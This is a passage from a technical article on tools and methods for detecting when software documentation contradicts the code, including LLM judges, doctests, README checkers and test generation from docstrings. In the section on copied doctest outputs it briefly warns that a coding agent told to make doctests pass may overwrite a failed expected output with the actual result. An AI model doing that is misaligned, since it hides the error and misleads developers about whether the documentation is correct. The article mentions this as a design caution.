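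A checker that flags everything has a precision equal to the base rate. Xu and colleagues confirmed errors in 53 of the 500 functions, or 11%, so a precision of 8% is about what flagging them all would give. On the old data, C4RLLaMA flagged 49% of the examples and was usually right. Whatever it used there to tell the two groups apart did not work on ordinary code. It may have learned something about how Panthaplackel and colleagues assembled the pairs, although the experiment doesn't show what.

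DocPrism's precision also fell between the two sets, but only from 78% to 58%. It uses a general-purpose model with a carefully designed prompt, and was not trained on the old data.

### Why models report too many problems

General-purpose models also flag too much. With Xu and colleagues' plainest prompt, LLaMA 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, flagged 90% to 95% of the functions in each of four programming languages. GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI, flagged 82% to 91% even when told to ignore omissions.

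On the 52 Python functions that Xu and colleagues labelled in full, 72% of the problems LLaMA reported in response to the plain prompt were omissions. A docstring is normally shorter than the code it describes, so a model can always find something missing. For example, it could report that the `chunk` docstring doesn't mention slicing, which is true but doesn't help someone looking for false statements.

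Telling the model to ignore omissions did not solve this. One prompt with that instruction also defined direct mismatches, over-promises and omissions, and required the conflicting passages and an explanation. With this prompt, LLaMA flagged 98% of the functions. Omissions fell to 28% of its reports, but only 10% of the reports were correct, so it must also have reported other problems that did not exist.

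DocPrism uses a method called local categorization with external filtering. The model fills in a form with eight fields. The first two are for short summaries of the documentation and the code. The other six are in pairs, one pair each for over-promises, direct mismatches and omissions. Each pair has a yes-or-no question, such as whether the documentation leaves out some of the code, and a space for evidence.

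The categorization is "local" because each question is right next to the space for its answer, so the model doesn't have to apply definitions from much earlier in the prompt. The filtering is "external" because an ordinary program deletes the answers about omissions after the model has finished, so the developer never sees them.

For `chunk`, the developer would see a report about "exactly" or about negative sizes, but not one about the undocumented TypeError.

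Xu and colleagues compared several designs on the 52 Python functions, using LLaMA 3.1 70B each time.

| Design | Functions flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 94% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Definitions, with an instruction to leave out omissions | 98% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Model labels each problem, program deletes omissions | 48% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| The same, with summaries first | 39% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
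| DocPrism's form | 14% | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Deleting omissions afterwards helped, but only when the model had labeled them as omissions. When it had to label each problem itself, it labeled some omissions as direct mismatches, so the filter did not remove them. In the version with summaries, half of the remaining reports were still omissions, whereas DocPrism's separate questions left none.

These figures depend on very few documentation errors. They imply that only six of the 52 functions had false documentation, and that DocPrism flagged seven functions, five of them correctly. Its recall was therefore five out of six, or 83%. Xu and colleagues report 71%, but this must be a mistake. An F1 score always lies between precision and recall, so it could not be 0.77 if both were 0.71. With a recall of 83%, the estimated share of functions in their main sample that have a documentation error falls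 from 15% to about 13%.

On the main sample, DocPrism's precision was 70% for TypeScript, 66% for Python, 58% for Java and 56% for C++. With GPT-4.1 instead of LLaMA, it flagged 17% to 24% of functions, depending on the language, compared with 14% to 19% with LLaMA. Xu and colleagues did not check how many of GPT-4.1's flags were correct, so the experiment shows that the form limits how many functions a stronger model flags, but not whether a stronger model makes fewer mistakes.

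Checks of commit messages also raise too many false alarms. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on true commit messages and on versions that language models had made false, for example by changing "add" to "remove". On average, the models caught 86% of the false messages (recall) but accepted only 64% of the true ones (specificity). Their average precision was 80%, but false messages were common in the test. If only a tenth of messages were false, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 21%. Asking the models to reason step by step improved precision and specificity but lowered recall. The models detected wrong file or component names more easily than misstated reasons for a change.

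### Errors that remain after the filter

Xu and colleagues classified DocPrism's 256 false positives in the main sample by cause. In 48% of them, LLaMA had misinterpreted the code or the text. For example, it treated some instructions for using a function as descriptions of what the function itself should do. In Tesseract, a text-recognition program, the comment on one routine describes it as designed for use with another routine, KDWalk. LLaMA flagged the comment because the routine contained no code for coordinating the two.

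Another 35% came from missing information about what other functions do. For example, the Python library Requests has a function that, according to its docstring, prints "bug information", which it gets by calling `info()`. LLaMA did not have the code of `info()` and reported that its relation to bug information was unclear. Of the rest, 10% were omissions that had slipped through. In 7%, the model interpreted the text and the code correctly but failed to connect them, for instance by missing that setting a client to `undefined` was a way of "expiring" it.

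A checker can avoid some of these errors by retrieving the missing definitions. ReFEree, which Bae and colleagues built, first maps which functions, classes and variables in a project depend on one another. It then gives the judging model, GPT-4.1-mini, only the definitions that the code uses directly, because following the dependencies further would bring in more irrelevant code. The model checks each sentence of a summary for a wrong name, a wrong type, a wrong account of what the code does, and irrelevant or unverifiable content. The summary's score is the share of these checks that it passes.

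Bae and colleagues measured how well the scores correlated with marks from 1 to 5 that annotators had settled on for whole summaries. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The extra definitions raised the average correlation from 0.40 to 0.46 for Python and from 0.44 to 0.48 for Java. The gain is modest, but ReFEree costs only about $0.004 per summary.

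### Comparing the judges with people

ReFEree looks much better when judged sentence by sentence. Its verdicts on individual checks matched the human labels 93% of the time in both languages. For example, it flagged a summary sentence that described a function as returning a list of the parts of a web address, when the code joined the parts and returned a single address.

Part of the gap between 93% and a correlation below 0.5 comes from how the scores are calculated. ReFEree gives every sentence and every check the same weight, so a wrong name in a minor remark lowers the score as much as a false statement about the function's main purpose. A person giving one overall mark would weigh them differently. The 93% may also overstate how well the judge detects errors, because if only one sentence in ten failed a given check, a judge that passed everything would be right 90% of the time.

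The choice of model mattered more than the extra definitions. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the correlation was 0.19 for Python and 0.37 for Java, compared with 0.46 and 0.48 with GPT-4.1-mini. Simply asking GPT-4.1-mini to mark the whole summary gave 0.40 and 0.36. BLEU, an older measure that counts word sequences shared with a human-written text, barely correlated with the human marks (0.02 for Python and 0.07 for Java). The `chunk` example shows why, since replacing "exactly size elements" with "at most size elements" makes the sentence true but leaves nearly all its words in place.

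The errors in these summaries were planted, and three language models had proposed the labels before people corrected them. Both choices probably made the judge's task easier. Kang and colleagues set a harder test, using comments that GPT-3 had written without any instruction to make mistakes. They took the 141 comments whose accuracy they could label without doubt and tried nine ways of predicting which ones contained a false statement:

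- Four were methods for detecting inconsistency: Deep-JIT in its post hoc form, DocChecker, and GPT-3 with and without step-by-step reasoning.
- Four measured similarity. BLEU and SentenceBERT compared the generated comment with the human one, while CodeT5 and CodeBERT compared it with the code.
- The last, CID, is a method for finding inaccurate answers in question-answering tasks.

None had a statistically significant relation to accuracy. Significance usually requires a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a relation at least that strong by chance if none existed. The lowest p-value was 0.156, for GPT-3 with step-by-step reasoning, and DocChecker's was above 0.7. With 141 comments, a p-value of 0.156 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, so the other eight correlations were weaker. A test of this size could miss a slight relation, but it would probably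 have detected one strong enough to be useful for filtering comments.

A newer experiment seems to contradict this. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents MemDocAgent, which documents whole projects and verifies each draft before saving it. Three of the researchers labelled 50 randomly chosen documents as pass or fail, and the verifier gave the same verdict on 47 of them. Its precision was 97% and its recall 94%.

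MemDocAgent's verifier, by contrast, takes half of its score from the agent's own marks for factual consistency, completeness and helpfulness. The other half comes from comparing the draft with documents that the agent has already written for related code. A language model splits the draft into claims, and DeBERTa, a smaller model, judges whether the earlier documents support the claims that mention the related code. The draft passes if its score is above 0.9. The mark for factual consistency makes up only a sixth of the score, so a draft with 0.5 for consistency and full marks for everything else would score 0.92 and pass.

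The comparison with earlier documents tests only whether the documentation is consistent with itself, not whether it matches the program. If two documents contain the same mistake, each will support the other. The verifier also treats a claim as a conflict whenever no related document supports it, even if none contradicts it. For example, MemDocAgent wrote that PySnooper, a Python debugging tool, is a library and not a command-line tool. The verifier flagged this as a conflict because the related document described only the tool's tracing and inspection features.

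A document that fails this check may well be true. The researchers read 29 documents that never passed and found no factual error that could seriously mislead a user. In 18 of them, the wording did not match a related document closely enough, and the other 11 were just below the threshold. Kang and colleagues' labels, by contrast, depended only on whether a comment contained a false statement. It is easier to notice that a draft doesn't explain a parameter than to notice that one of several explanations is wrong, which may account for much of the difference between the two results.

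The experiments also used different models. Kang and colleagues used GPT-3 and older classifiers, while MemDocAgent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B or GPT-5-mini. Running a newer judge on the 141 comments would show how much of the improvement comes from the model, but neither group did this. In both experiments a model judged its own text, so self-judgement alone does not explain why only one worked.

*Remember Your Trace* also ranks documentation systems by comparing their claims with code, one claim at a time. GPT-4o-mini extracts the claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judges each one against the relevant code. Haiku accepted 98.3% of the relevant claims that MemDocAgent wrote with GPT-5-mini, 84.5% of those in the introductory files written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 81.5% of those from DeepWiki, a commercial documentation service. The agreement on 47 of 50 documents concerned MemDocAgent's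 own verifier, so it is not evidence that Haiku's verdicts are right. If Haiku wrongly rejected even 2% of true claims, that could account for every error it counted against MemDocAgent.

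## Running the examples and commands in the documentation

A model that compares text with code can misread the code, but running the program shows what it does. Documentation often already contains something to run, such as a sample call with its result or a list of installation commands. A doctest is a documentation example that a tool runs to check whether the result matches the output printed beside it. The name comes from Python's `doctest` module, and Rust and Go have similar tools.

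### How doctests work

According to its official guide, Python's *doctest* module searches docstrings for lines that begin with `>>>`, the prompt of Python's interactive console. Lines that begin with `...` continue the same piece of code. Whatever follows, up to the next `>>>` or a blank line, is the expected output. The module runs the code and compares what it prints with the expected output, and by default a difference of one character is a failure. Each docstring starts with a fresh copy of the tested module's variables, so its examples can't depend on variables set in another docstring.

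For `chunk`, the module runs `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4], 2)`, gets `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` and reports success, although two sentences in the docstring are false. A pass establishes only that this call printed this text in this environment. The comparison doesn't involve the prose at all. Somebody could add an example that contradicts the docstring's first sentence, and it would pass too:

```python
>>> chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)
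[[1, 2], [3, 4], [5]]
```

Rust's `rustdoc` tool treats each code block in a documentation comment as a test unless the author marks it otherwise. According to the official guide, *Documentation tests*, an example passes if it compiles and runs without panicking (stopping on an unrecoverable error). The tool doesn't compare printed output, so an example that calls a function without an assertion about the result will pass even if the result is wrong. Authors can also start a line with `#` to run it without showing it to the reader. This keeps examples short, but the visible lines may not work when copied on their own.

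Go's examples are functions with names that begin with `Example`, kept in the project's test files. Gerrand (2015), in *Testable Examples in Go*, shows one that prints the reverse of "hello" and ends with the comment `// Output: olleh`. Go compares the printed text with the comment and displays the example next to the documentation of the function it illustrates. Gerrand writes that executable documentation "guarantees that the information will not go out of date", but Go checks only the example's output, so the sentences around it can still become outdated.

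Some examples print something different each time, fail on purpose or need a network connection. The three languages handle these cases as follows. The description of Go's option for unordered lines comes from Debian's copy of the Go manual.

| Situation | Python | Rust | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output varies | `ELLIPSIS` lets `...` match any text | Assert only the part that stays the same | `Unordered output:` ignores the order of the lines |
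| The example should fail | Write out the expected error | `should_panic`, or `compile_fail` if it should not compile | Print the returned error like any other output |
| The example can't run in a test | `SKIP` leaves it out | `no_run` only compiles it, and `ignore` leaves it out | Without an `Output:` comment, Go only compiles it |

Most of these options make it easier for an example to pass. In Python, `...` can hide a memory address that changes between runs, but `[[1, 2], ...]` accepts any longer list of pieces that begins with `[1, 2]`. Sorting a set before printing it is safer than hiding its contents with `...`. When an example should raise an exception, Python ignores the lines that show where the error happened and compares only the exception's type and message. Rust's `should_panic` accepts any panic, and `compile_fail` accepts any compilation error, including one from a misspelled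 name.

### Expected outputs copied from a run

The easiest way to write a doctest is to run the function in a console and paste the session into the docstring, which the Python guide says works in most cases. But then the expected output comes from the program being tested. If the function always gives the same result for the same input, the test cannot fail when it is first written and can only detect later changes.

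Detecting later changes is still useful. In the Python guide, the author writes that he is "still amazed" at how often a "harmless" change breaks one of his examples. The 2016 paper *Forward Modeling of Large-Scale Structure* describes Halotools, an astrophysics library whose user-facing docstrings each contain an example that also runs as a test. If a change breaks an example, the developers must resolve the failure before merging the change.

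But a copied output can't expose a sentence that was false from the start. Suppose that a coding agent wants to illustrate the ValueError sentence in `chunk` and runs the function with a size of −1. It gets an empty list. If it pastes `[]` into the docstring, the doctest passes and the false sentence remains. But if it first writes down what the sentence implies, the example looks like this:

```python
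>>> chunk([1, 2], -1)  # doctest: +IGNORE_EXCEPTION_DETAIL
Traceback (most recent call last):
    ...
ValueError: size must be positive
```

This doctest fails because the call doesn't raise an exception. The option on the first line makes Python compare only the exception type, since the docstring doesn't specify a message.

The expected output therefore has to come from the text, before anyone runs the code. One way to ensure this is to have a model write the outputs without access to the program, a small version of generating whole tests from the prose. The build should also keep the result of the first run, because an agent told to make all the doctests pass may replace a failed prediction with the actual output, erasing the evidence that the text was wrong.

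Some examples seem never to have been run. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) lists faults in ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes. They include doctests that call an object's methods without first creating the object, and docstrings that use names different from those in the code. Running the doctests would have exposed the first fault.

### Producing the sentence and the test together

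Another approach creates a sentence and its test from the same information. *Generating Unit Tests for Documentation* (Nassif, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) presents DScribe, a Java tool that does this with templates. Each template contains a sentence and a test with the same blanks. One sentence reads "$method$ will throw an exception of type $excep$ if the argument is $arg$", and its test calls the method with that argument and checks for that exception. A developer fills in the blanks once, and DScribe then writes the test to a separate file and puts the sentence in the Javadoc, with a tag showing that a test supports it.

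A Python version of DScribe could generate the sentence "`chunk` raises ValueError if `size` is −1" along with a test. The test would fail, showing that the sentence is false. The method works best when the test checks everything the sentence states. DScribe does not enforce this, because a template's sentence can be any text. Someone could write a template whose sentence says "if `size` is not positive" but whose test checks only zero.

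To see how much such a tool might help, Nassif and colleagues examined 293 methods in Apache Commons IO, a mature Java library for working with files. They found 835 exception specifications that they could check, each stating that a method throws a certain exception under a certain condition. Only 122 of these (15%) appeared in all three of the code, the documentation and the tests.

Most of these specifications lacked only a test, so this 85% is not an error rate for the documentation. The documentation contained 590 of the 835 specifications and omitted the other 245. Of the 590, 10 (1.7%) did not match the code, and 115 described the condition only broadly, as in "if source is invalid", without saying whether that meant a missing file or a directory. The counts are probably too low, since two other researchers re-examined 20 of the methods and found 49 specifications, ten of which the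 first reader had missed.

Five templates could express 810 of the 835 specifications. Ten of the remaining 25 were the false ones, for which the generated tests would have failed. For the other 15, the researchers couldn't easily create the conditions that trigger the exception, such as a read error on a file that the method opens itself. Descriptions of exceptions are unusually repetitive, though, and descriptions of what a function computes would need many more templates.

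### Following a README in a clean environment

A README, the introductory file of a software project, usually explains how to install and use the program. Python and Rust can run the code examples in a README as doctests, but ordinary documentation tools don't test whether its installation commands, file paths and settings work. *Linting Style and Substance in READMEs* (Mynampaty, Josephine and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 programs that check documents for faults in style and structure, and none ran the code in a document.

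A direct way to check documentation is to follow its instructions as a new user would. A tester starts a container (an isolated system) with only the software the README lists as required. A script then runs the commands in order and stops at the first failure.

The developer's own computer is a poor place for this test because it already has the right libraries and settings. *Gistable* (Horton and Parnin, 2018) studied short Python programs that people had shared on GitHub and found that 75.6% needed non-trivial configuration before they would run. The missing pieces included libraries, configuration files and a particular operating system. Guessing the obvious name for a missing resource worked less than half the time. These programs were not documentation, so the rate for READMEs may be very different, but an author can easily leave the same things out of a README.

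A command can also finish without an error and still not do what the README describes. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. Its README gave `youtube-dl -U` as the command for updating the program. In February 2023, a change at YouTube broke the program. The developers fixed the code the next day but did not publish a new release, so the command reported that users already had the latest version. Over the next three and a half months, 518 of the 670 problems users reported (77%) concerned this failure. A script that looked only for error codes would have passed the command, so the test also has to check that the updated program can download a video.

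A coding agent can follow instructions that are too loosely written for a script, but it may also work around their mistakes, for example by finding the right command when the documented one fails. The tester should therefore record every departure from the instructions as a possible error, even if the installation succeeds. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) provides useful categories for this record, including missing dependencies, incorrect commands, missing files, steps in the wrong order and incompatible versions.

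*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) shows why success alone is not enough. It concerns files such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. In one example, which involved an outdated instruction in the code analysis tool pyflow, an agent fixed a bug and passed the final tests in all three runs, so recording only success would have shown no difference between them. The paper also cites an earlier count by Treude and Baltes, who found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 projects.

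Tutorials have a further problem, because their example programs are often stored far from the code they use. *User documentation and training at Belle II* (2020) describes this problem at Belle II, a particle physics experiment, where a programmer who changed the analysis software might not know that a tutorial depended on it. The team added the tutorial scripts to the automatic tests, so nobody can merge a change that breaks one. The scripts need data files that are too large to store with the code, so the team keeps the files on a server and other machines copy them from there.

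### Finding the changes that make a README false

Following every instruction in a README after every change would be slow, and many of its statements are not commands. READU (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) instead looks for contradictions between a project's documents and other sources of facts. It is a just-in-time checker, so it examines each commit for errors that the commit introduced.

READU first filters out commits that are unlikely to affect the documents. Two agents then examine each remaining commit. One searches the project for code, settings or other documents that contradict the text. The other checks facts outside the project, for example by opening web addresses or looking up packages. A separate model call removes duplicates and weak warnings, and another agent writes a correction. In Linux, for example, READU found a guide with instructions to supply a function called `mmap`,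 which a commit had replaced with `mmap_prepare`.

Baek and colleagues ran READU on 6,000 commits, 1,000 from each of six large projects, and compared it with more general tools. All the tools used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Tool | Real errors | False alarms | Precision | Time per commit | Cost per commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READU | 244 | 81 | 75% | 47 s | $0.0066 |
| Codex Review | 64 | 38 | 63% | 131 s | $0.0073 |
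| Mini-SWE-agent | 63 | 45 | 58% | 24 s | $0.0010 |
| One model call | 29 | 18 | 62% | 122 s | $0.0102 |

Codex Review is OpenAI's tool for reviewing code changes. The researchers ran it with its normal instructions but told Mini-SWE-agent, a general coding agent, to look for documentation errors. The comparison with Codex Review therefore partly reflects this difference in instructions. Every tool's recall is unknown because the researchers did not search all 6,000 commits by hand.

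Of READU's 81 false alarms, 32 were about plausible errors that were older than the commit. They count as false because READU is supposed to report only new errors, but someone who wants correct documentation might welcome them. In another 14, the document was deliberately incomplete, such as a list of examples that READU treated as a full list. Of the 244 real errors, 48 were also omissions, where the documents left out new features or settings.

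The researchers reported 66 errors to the projects, including some from an earlier run. Maintainers of Linux, Spring Boot and TensorFlow confirmed all 44 errors reported to them and had fixed 26 by the time of the paper. The other three projects did not respond. Two of those, Ollama and AutoGPT, account for 195 of the 244 errors in the table, so the 75% precision depends mostly on the researchers' own judgement. Two of the researchers labelled the same alarms independently and agreed on 92% of them.

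Reading the documentation and running its instructions found different errors, so a project that has the resources for both kinds of check should use both. Mini-SWE-agent found 34 errors that READU and Codex Review both missed. Of these, 22 were invalid instructions, which it often discovered by trying them. In React, a library for building web pages, it found seven errors, while READU found three.

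Gao and colleagues built a simpler tool that reads a pull request and predicts which paragraphs of the project's main README need an update. In Baek and colleagues' comparison, it raised 29 false alarms and found only 7 errors, partly because 228 of the errors that READU found were in other files.

Gao and colleagues' evaluation shows how a low base rate reduces precision. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests in their collection changed the README. Their best version flagged half of the pull requests that did and about 1.3% of the rest. At a base rate of 1%, only 28% of the flagged pull requests would be ones that changed the README.

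That calculation treats an alarm as false whenever the developers left the README unchanged, but they may have overlooked a necessary update. To check for missed updates, the researchers ran the tool on the full history of 20 projects. It flagged 1,832 pull requests that had not changed the README. In 425 of these, somebody edited the predicted section within a month. The researchers read 163 of the 425 and judged that developers had missed a necessary update in 35 (21.5%). Developers had since made 25 of those updates, and the other 10 were still needed.

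The 21.5% comes from the group of alarms that the researchers picked as most likely to contain missed updates, so it does not apply to all 1,832. If the rate held for all 425 alarms in that group, there would be about 91 missed updates, or 5% of the 1,832, plus an unknown number among the rest. A maintainer of JabRef, a program for managing references, found two missed updates among four alarms with no later edit. The same maintainer said he would expect two-thirds to three-quarters of a tool's suggestions to be right. READU's measured precision meets that standard, but the 28% does not.

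### Adding the checks to automated builds

Many projects build and test their software automatically whenever somebody proposes a change. A sensible order is to start with the fast checks that rarely raise false alarms:

1. Look up names and links on every change.
2. Run the doctests on every change and block the merge if one fails. In Rust's published timings, this took 4.6 seconds for a library called `sysinfo` and 102 seconds for Rust's core library. Nearly all the work was compiling the examples, so recent versions of Rust combine them and compile them together. The build should also list the examples that it skipped or only compiled, since a growing list means that the tests cover less of the documentation.
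3. Compare each commit with the READMEs and guides. At READU's average cost, all 6,000 commits would come to about $40, or 16 cents for each real error. A quarter of its alarms were false, so they should appear as comments that a developer can dismiss, and should not block a merge.
4. Follow the installation instructions and tutorials in a clean environment before each release, and whenever somebody edits them. This check should also run on a schedule, such as once a night, because a package or website can change and make the instructions false when nobody has touched the project.

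## Generating tests from the documentation

A doctest covers only the calls its author chose to show, so the one in the `chunk` docstring misses both false sentences. Kang and colleagues therefore had a language model write new tests from the prose, a method they call document testing. A failing test suggests that the text is wrong and gives the developer a specific input to examine.

### From a comment to a score

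Kang and colleagues built their checker for Java. It works in five steps:

1. Collect the method's signature (its name, parameters and types), the name of its class, and the constructors that tests need for creating objects. Leave out the method's body, so that the tests come from the comment and not from the code.
2. Find existing tests that use the same class or call a method with the same name, and include them as examples. If a project has no tests, the test generator EvoSuite can supply some.
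3. Ask the model to list the claims that a test could check, in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]".
4. Ask for three tests of each claim.
5. Add the tests to the project's own test files, run them, and ignore any that don't compile.

For `chunk`, the third step might produce "WHEN size is not positive, THEN the function raises ValueError". If the model then tested sizes of 0, −1 and −3, the test for 0 would pass and the other two would fail.

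One real case involved a method in JFreeChart, a Java library for drawing charts. According to the generated comment, the method returns null if it doesn't recognise a column name. The model wrote a test that called the method with the column name "UnknownCol" and expected null, but the method threw an exception. A developer who sees this test fail knows which part of the comment to correct.

A generated test may itself be wrong, so a single failure doesn't prove that the document is inaccurate. Kang and colleagues combine the test results using Bayes' rule, which calculates how a probability should change given new evidence. The method works only if a generated test is more likely to pass when the document is accurate than when it is inaccurate.

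Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. Odds of 4:1 that a document is accurate mean a probability of 80%. Each test result multiplies the odds by its probability for an accurate document divided by its probability for an inaccurate one. That ratio is p1/p2 for a pass and (1 − p1)/(1 − p2) for a failure, so

odds after the tests = odds before × (p1/p2)^passes × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p2))^failures.

Suppose that p1 is 0.9, p2 is 0.6, and the odds start at 4:1. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. After three passes and one failure, the odds are 4 × 1.5³ × 0.25, or about 3.4:1. The probability has fallen from 80% to 77% because one failure slightly outweighs three passes.

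If all the documents start with the same odds, ranking them doesn't require knowing what those odds are. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and dividing by log(p1/p2) gives

score = passes − w × failures, where w = −log((1 − p1)/(1 − p2)) / log(p1/p2).

In this example w also happens to be about 3.4, so one failure counts as much as 3.4 passes. The paper prints the formula for w upside down, which would give 0.29 and make a failure count for less than a pass. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because Kang and colleagues chose values of w directly.

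Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the tests are independent both when the document is accurate and when it is not. Three tests of the same claim are not independent, because a model that misreads the claim will probably get all three wrong. The formula treats three failures as separate evidence and reduces odds of 4:1 to 1:16. If the tests always fail together, the three failures provide only as much evidence as one, and the odds should fall to 1:1. A missing file can also make tests fail together. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, a test tried to read a file that did not exist, and nearly all the tests of an accurate comment failed.

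The formula also gives every test of an inaccurate document the same chance of failing. But if a comment makes five claims and only one is false, 12 of its 15 tests check true statements. Scoring each claim separately would avoid this problem and show developers which sentence to correct.

### How well the score separates true comments from false ones

Kang and colleagues tried document testing on the 141 comments for which nine other predictors had failed. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which had also written the comments. They left out comments that were wrong only about the developer's intent or that referred to nonexistent code, since tests of behaviour can't be expected to detect those errors.

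The score reached a ROC-AUC of 0.67, which is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one. Guessing would give 0.5. On comments by StarCoder, the ROC-AUC was 0.63. The score worked best when w was above 10, so passing tests did little more than break ties. Kang and colleagues attribute this to their labels, which counted a comment as inaccurate if it contained one false statement, however many of its tests passed.

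Weighting failures this heavily penalises long comments. If each test of an accurate comment has an independent 90% chance of passing, a comment with five claims has only a 21% chance of passing all 15 tests.

Kang and colleagues also considered using the score to filter comments. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, they found that rejecting every comment below 0.8 would remove 46% of the inaccurate comments and 28% of the correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 comments were wrong, this filter would reject 92 wrong comments and 224 correct ones, reducing the share of wrong comments from 20% to 16%. That improvement is small for the number of correct comments lost, so at this accuracy the tests are more useful as evidence for a developer than as an automatic filter.

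Some false alarms occurred because the model tested claims that the comments didn't make. For example, one comment described a method as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it because a later version may remove it. The model misread this as a claim that calling the method would have no effect, and the test it wrote failed even though the comment was true.

### Why the model should not see the code

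Most test generators show the model the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how this affects the tests. They had five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) write programs for three sets of programming tasks. They kept programs that gave wrong results, preferring those with hard-to-detect faults, and asked the model that wrote each program to write tests for it.

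Tests that a model wrote in a fresh conversation, from the task description alone, detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program. Giving the model the description as well as the code improved the result by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone, which was not statistically significant. The models therefore seem to have made little use of the description once they could read the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to review their own tests did not solve the problem.

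In these tasks the description was right and the code was wrong. A documentation checker usually looks for wrong descriptions of correct code, but its tests would also miss errors if their expected results came from the code. A coding agent that has just written a function and its docstring should therefore generate the tests in a new conversation that contains the docstring and signature but not the function body.

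Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation*, that a docstring generated from buggy code still derives from that code, even if the model that writes the tests sees only the docstring. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), two models each wrote docstrings for 318 buggy methods, using a prompt meant to stop the bugs from carrying over into the text. Still, 15% of Gemini's docstrings and 21% of Qwen's described the bug as normal behaviour. Another 62% and 47%, respectively, described what the method should have done.

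When a program has a bug, docstrings that describe the correct behaviour help find it. In the same study, Gemini's tests detected 100 bugs, 80 of them through such docstrings. But document testing should flag these docstrings, because they don't match what the program does, and pass docstrings that describe the buggy behaviour.

### How often generated tests are wrong

Models write many wrong tests even when they can't see the code. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder and a small Gemma model write tests from descriptions of Python problems. They counted a test as valid if a trusted solution passed it. When the models wrote each test in one step, 35% to 70% were valid, depending on the model and the problems. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) found that 60% to 73% of generated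 tests were correct.

Taherkhani and colleagues raised the share of valid tests to between 51% and 77% by dividing the work into two steps. The model first chose the inputs and wrote the call. It then filled in the expected result several times, and the researchers kept the most common answer. Of the 100 invalid tests they examined, 28 checked for behaviour that the description did not specify, 19 used a wrong function or called one incorrectly, and 12 resulted from unclear or incomplete descriptions.

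Models guess more when the text they work from contains less information. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write tests for small Python functions. When the model had only a short request, its tests rejected 33% of the correct programs. For a function that formats durations, for example, a test might expect "1h 0m 0s" when the right answer was "1h". When the model had a full list of the rules, its tests rejected none of the correct programs. The same rules written as an ordinary paragraph also helped. With that paragraph, the model wrote tests that caught 27 of 30 faulty programs, compared with 2 of 30 when it planned its tests without the rules.

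Haeri and Ghelichi wrote most of the tasks themselves and chose ones with special cases that are easy to forget, so the benefit on ordinary code may be smaller. But on six tasks that followed published standards, the tests with the rules caught every faulty program, while those without the rules caught 32%. This suggests that document testing will raise few false alarms on a detailed docstring and many on a vague one.

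Generated tests fail on real systems for several reasons. *APITestGenie* (2026) describes a tool that generates tests for web services from their requirements and specifications. Of 40 tests that ran and failed, only 14 (35%) revealed a problem with the service or its documentation. The service had a defect in 12 of these cases, and the documentation was insufficient in the other 2. Of the remaining 26 tests, 19 were wrong and 7 failed because of the test environment.

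### Checking the tests against regenerated code

Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, remove many of these false alarms by having the model write the method again from its documentation. If the new code passes a test that the real code fails, the model has interpreted the text the same way twice, and the real code does something else. Their tool follows these steps:

1. A model lists the behaviours that the documentation describes and writes a test for each, without seeing the method's body. There are about eight tests per method on average.
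2. The tool runs the tests on the real code. If they don't compile, the model gets three attempts to repair them, after which the tool gives up and reports nothing.
3. If every test passes, the tool reports nothing.
4. If any test fails, the model receives the class with the method's body removed and writes a new body from the documentation.
5. The tool runs the same tests on the new code and compares the results.

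| Real code | Regenerated code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The text and the code agree on this point, or the test is trivial |
| Fails | Fails | The test is wrong |
| Fails | Passes | The text and the real code disagree |
| Passes | Fails | The regenerated code is wrong |

CASCADE reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the real code and passes on the regenerated code, and no test does the opposite. A test that does the opposite suggests that the regenerated code isn't a reliable standard, so CASCADE discards all the evidence it has about that method.

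Kiecker and colleagues illustrate this with `startsWithAny`, a method in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. It checks whether a text starts with any of several strings. Its Javadoc wrongly described the comparison as "case insensitive", when the method treats capital and small letters as different. The mistake is hard to see in the code because another method makes the comparison. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini directly whether the Javadoc and code were inconsistent, it usually answered no.

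A test generated from the Javadoc might check that "HELLO World!" starts with "hell". The real code fails this test but code that follows the Javadoc passes it, so CASCADE reports a mismatch. If the model had wrongly assumed that the text must start with every string on the list, its test would fail on both versions and CASCADE would ignore it. The library's developers later corrected the one wrong word in the Javadoc.

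With `chunk`, the result would depend on how the model rewrote the function. Suppose that it generated these three tests:

- Splitting five items with a size of 2 gives lists of exactly two elements. The real code fails.
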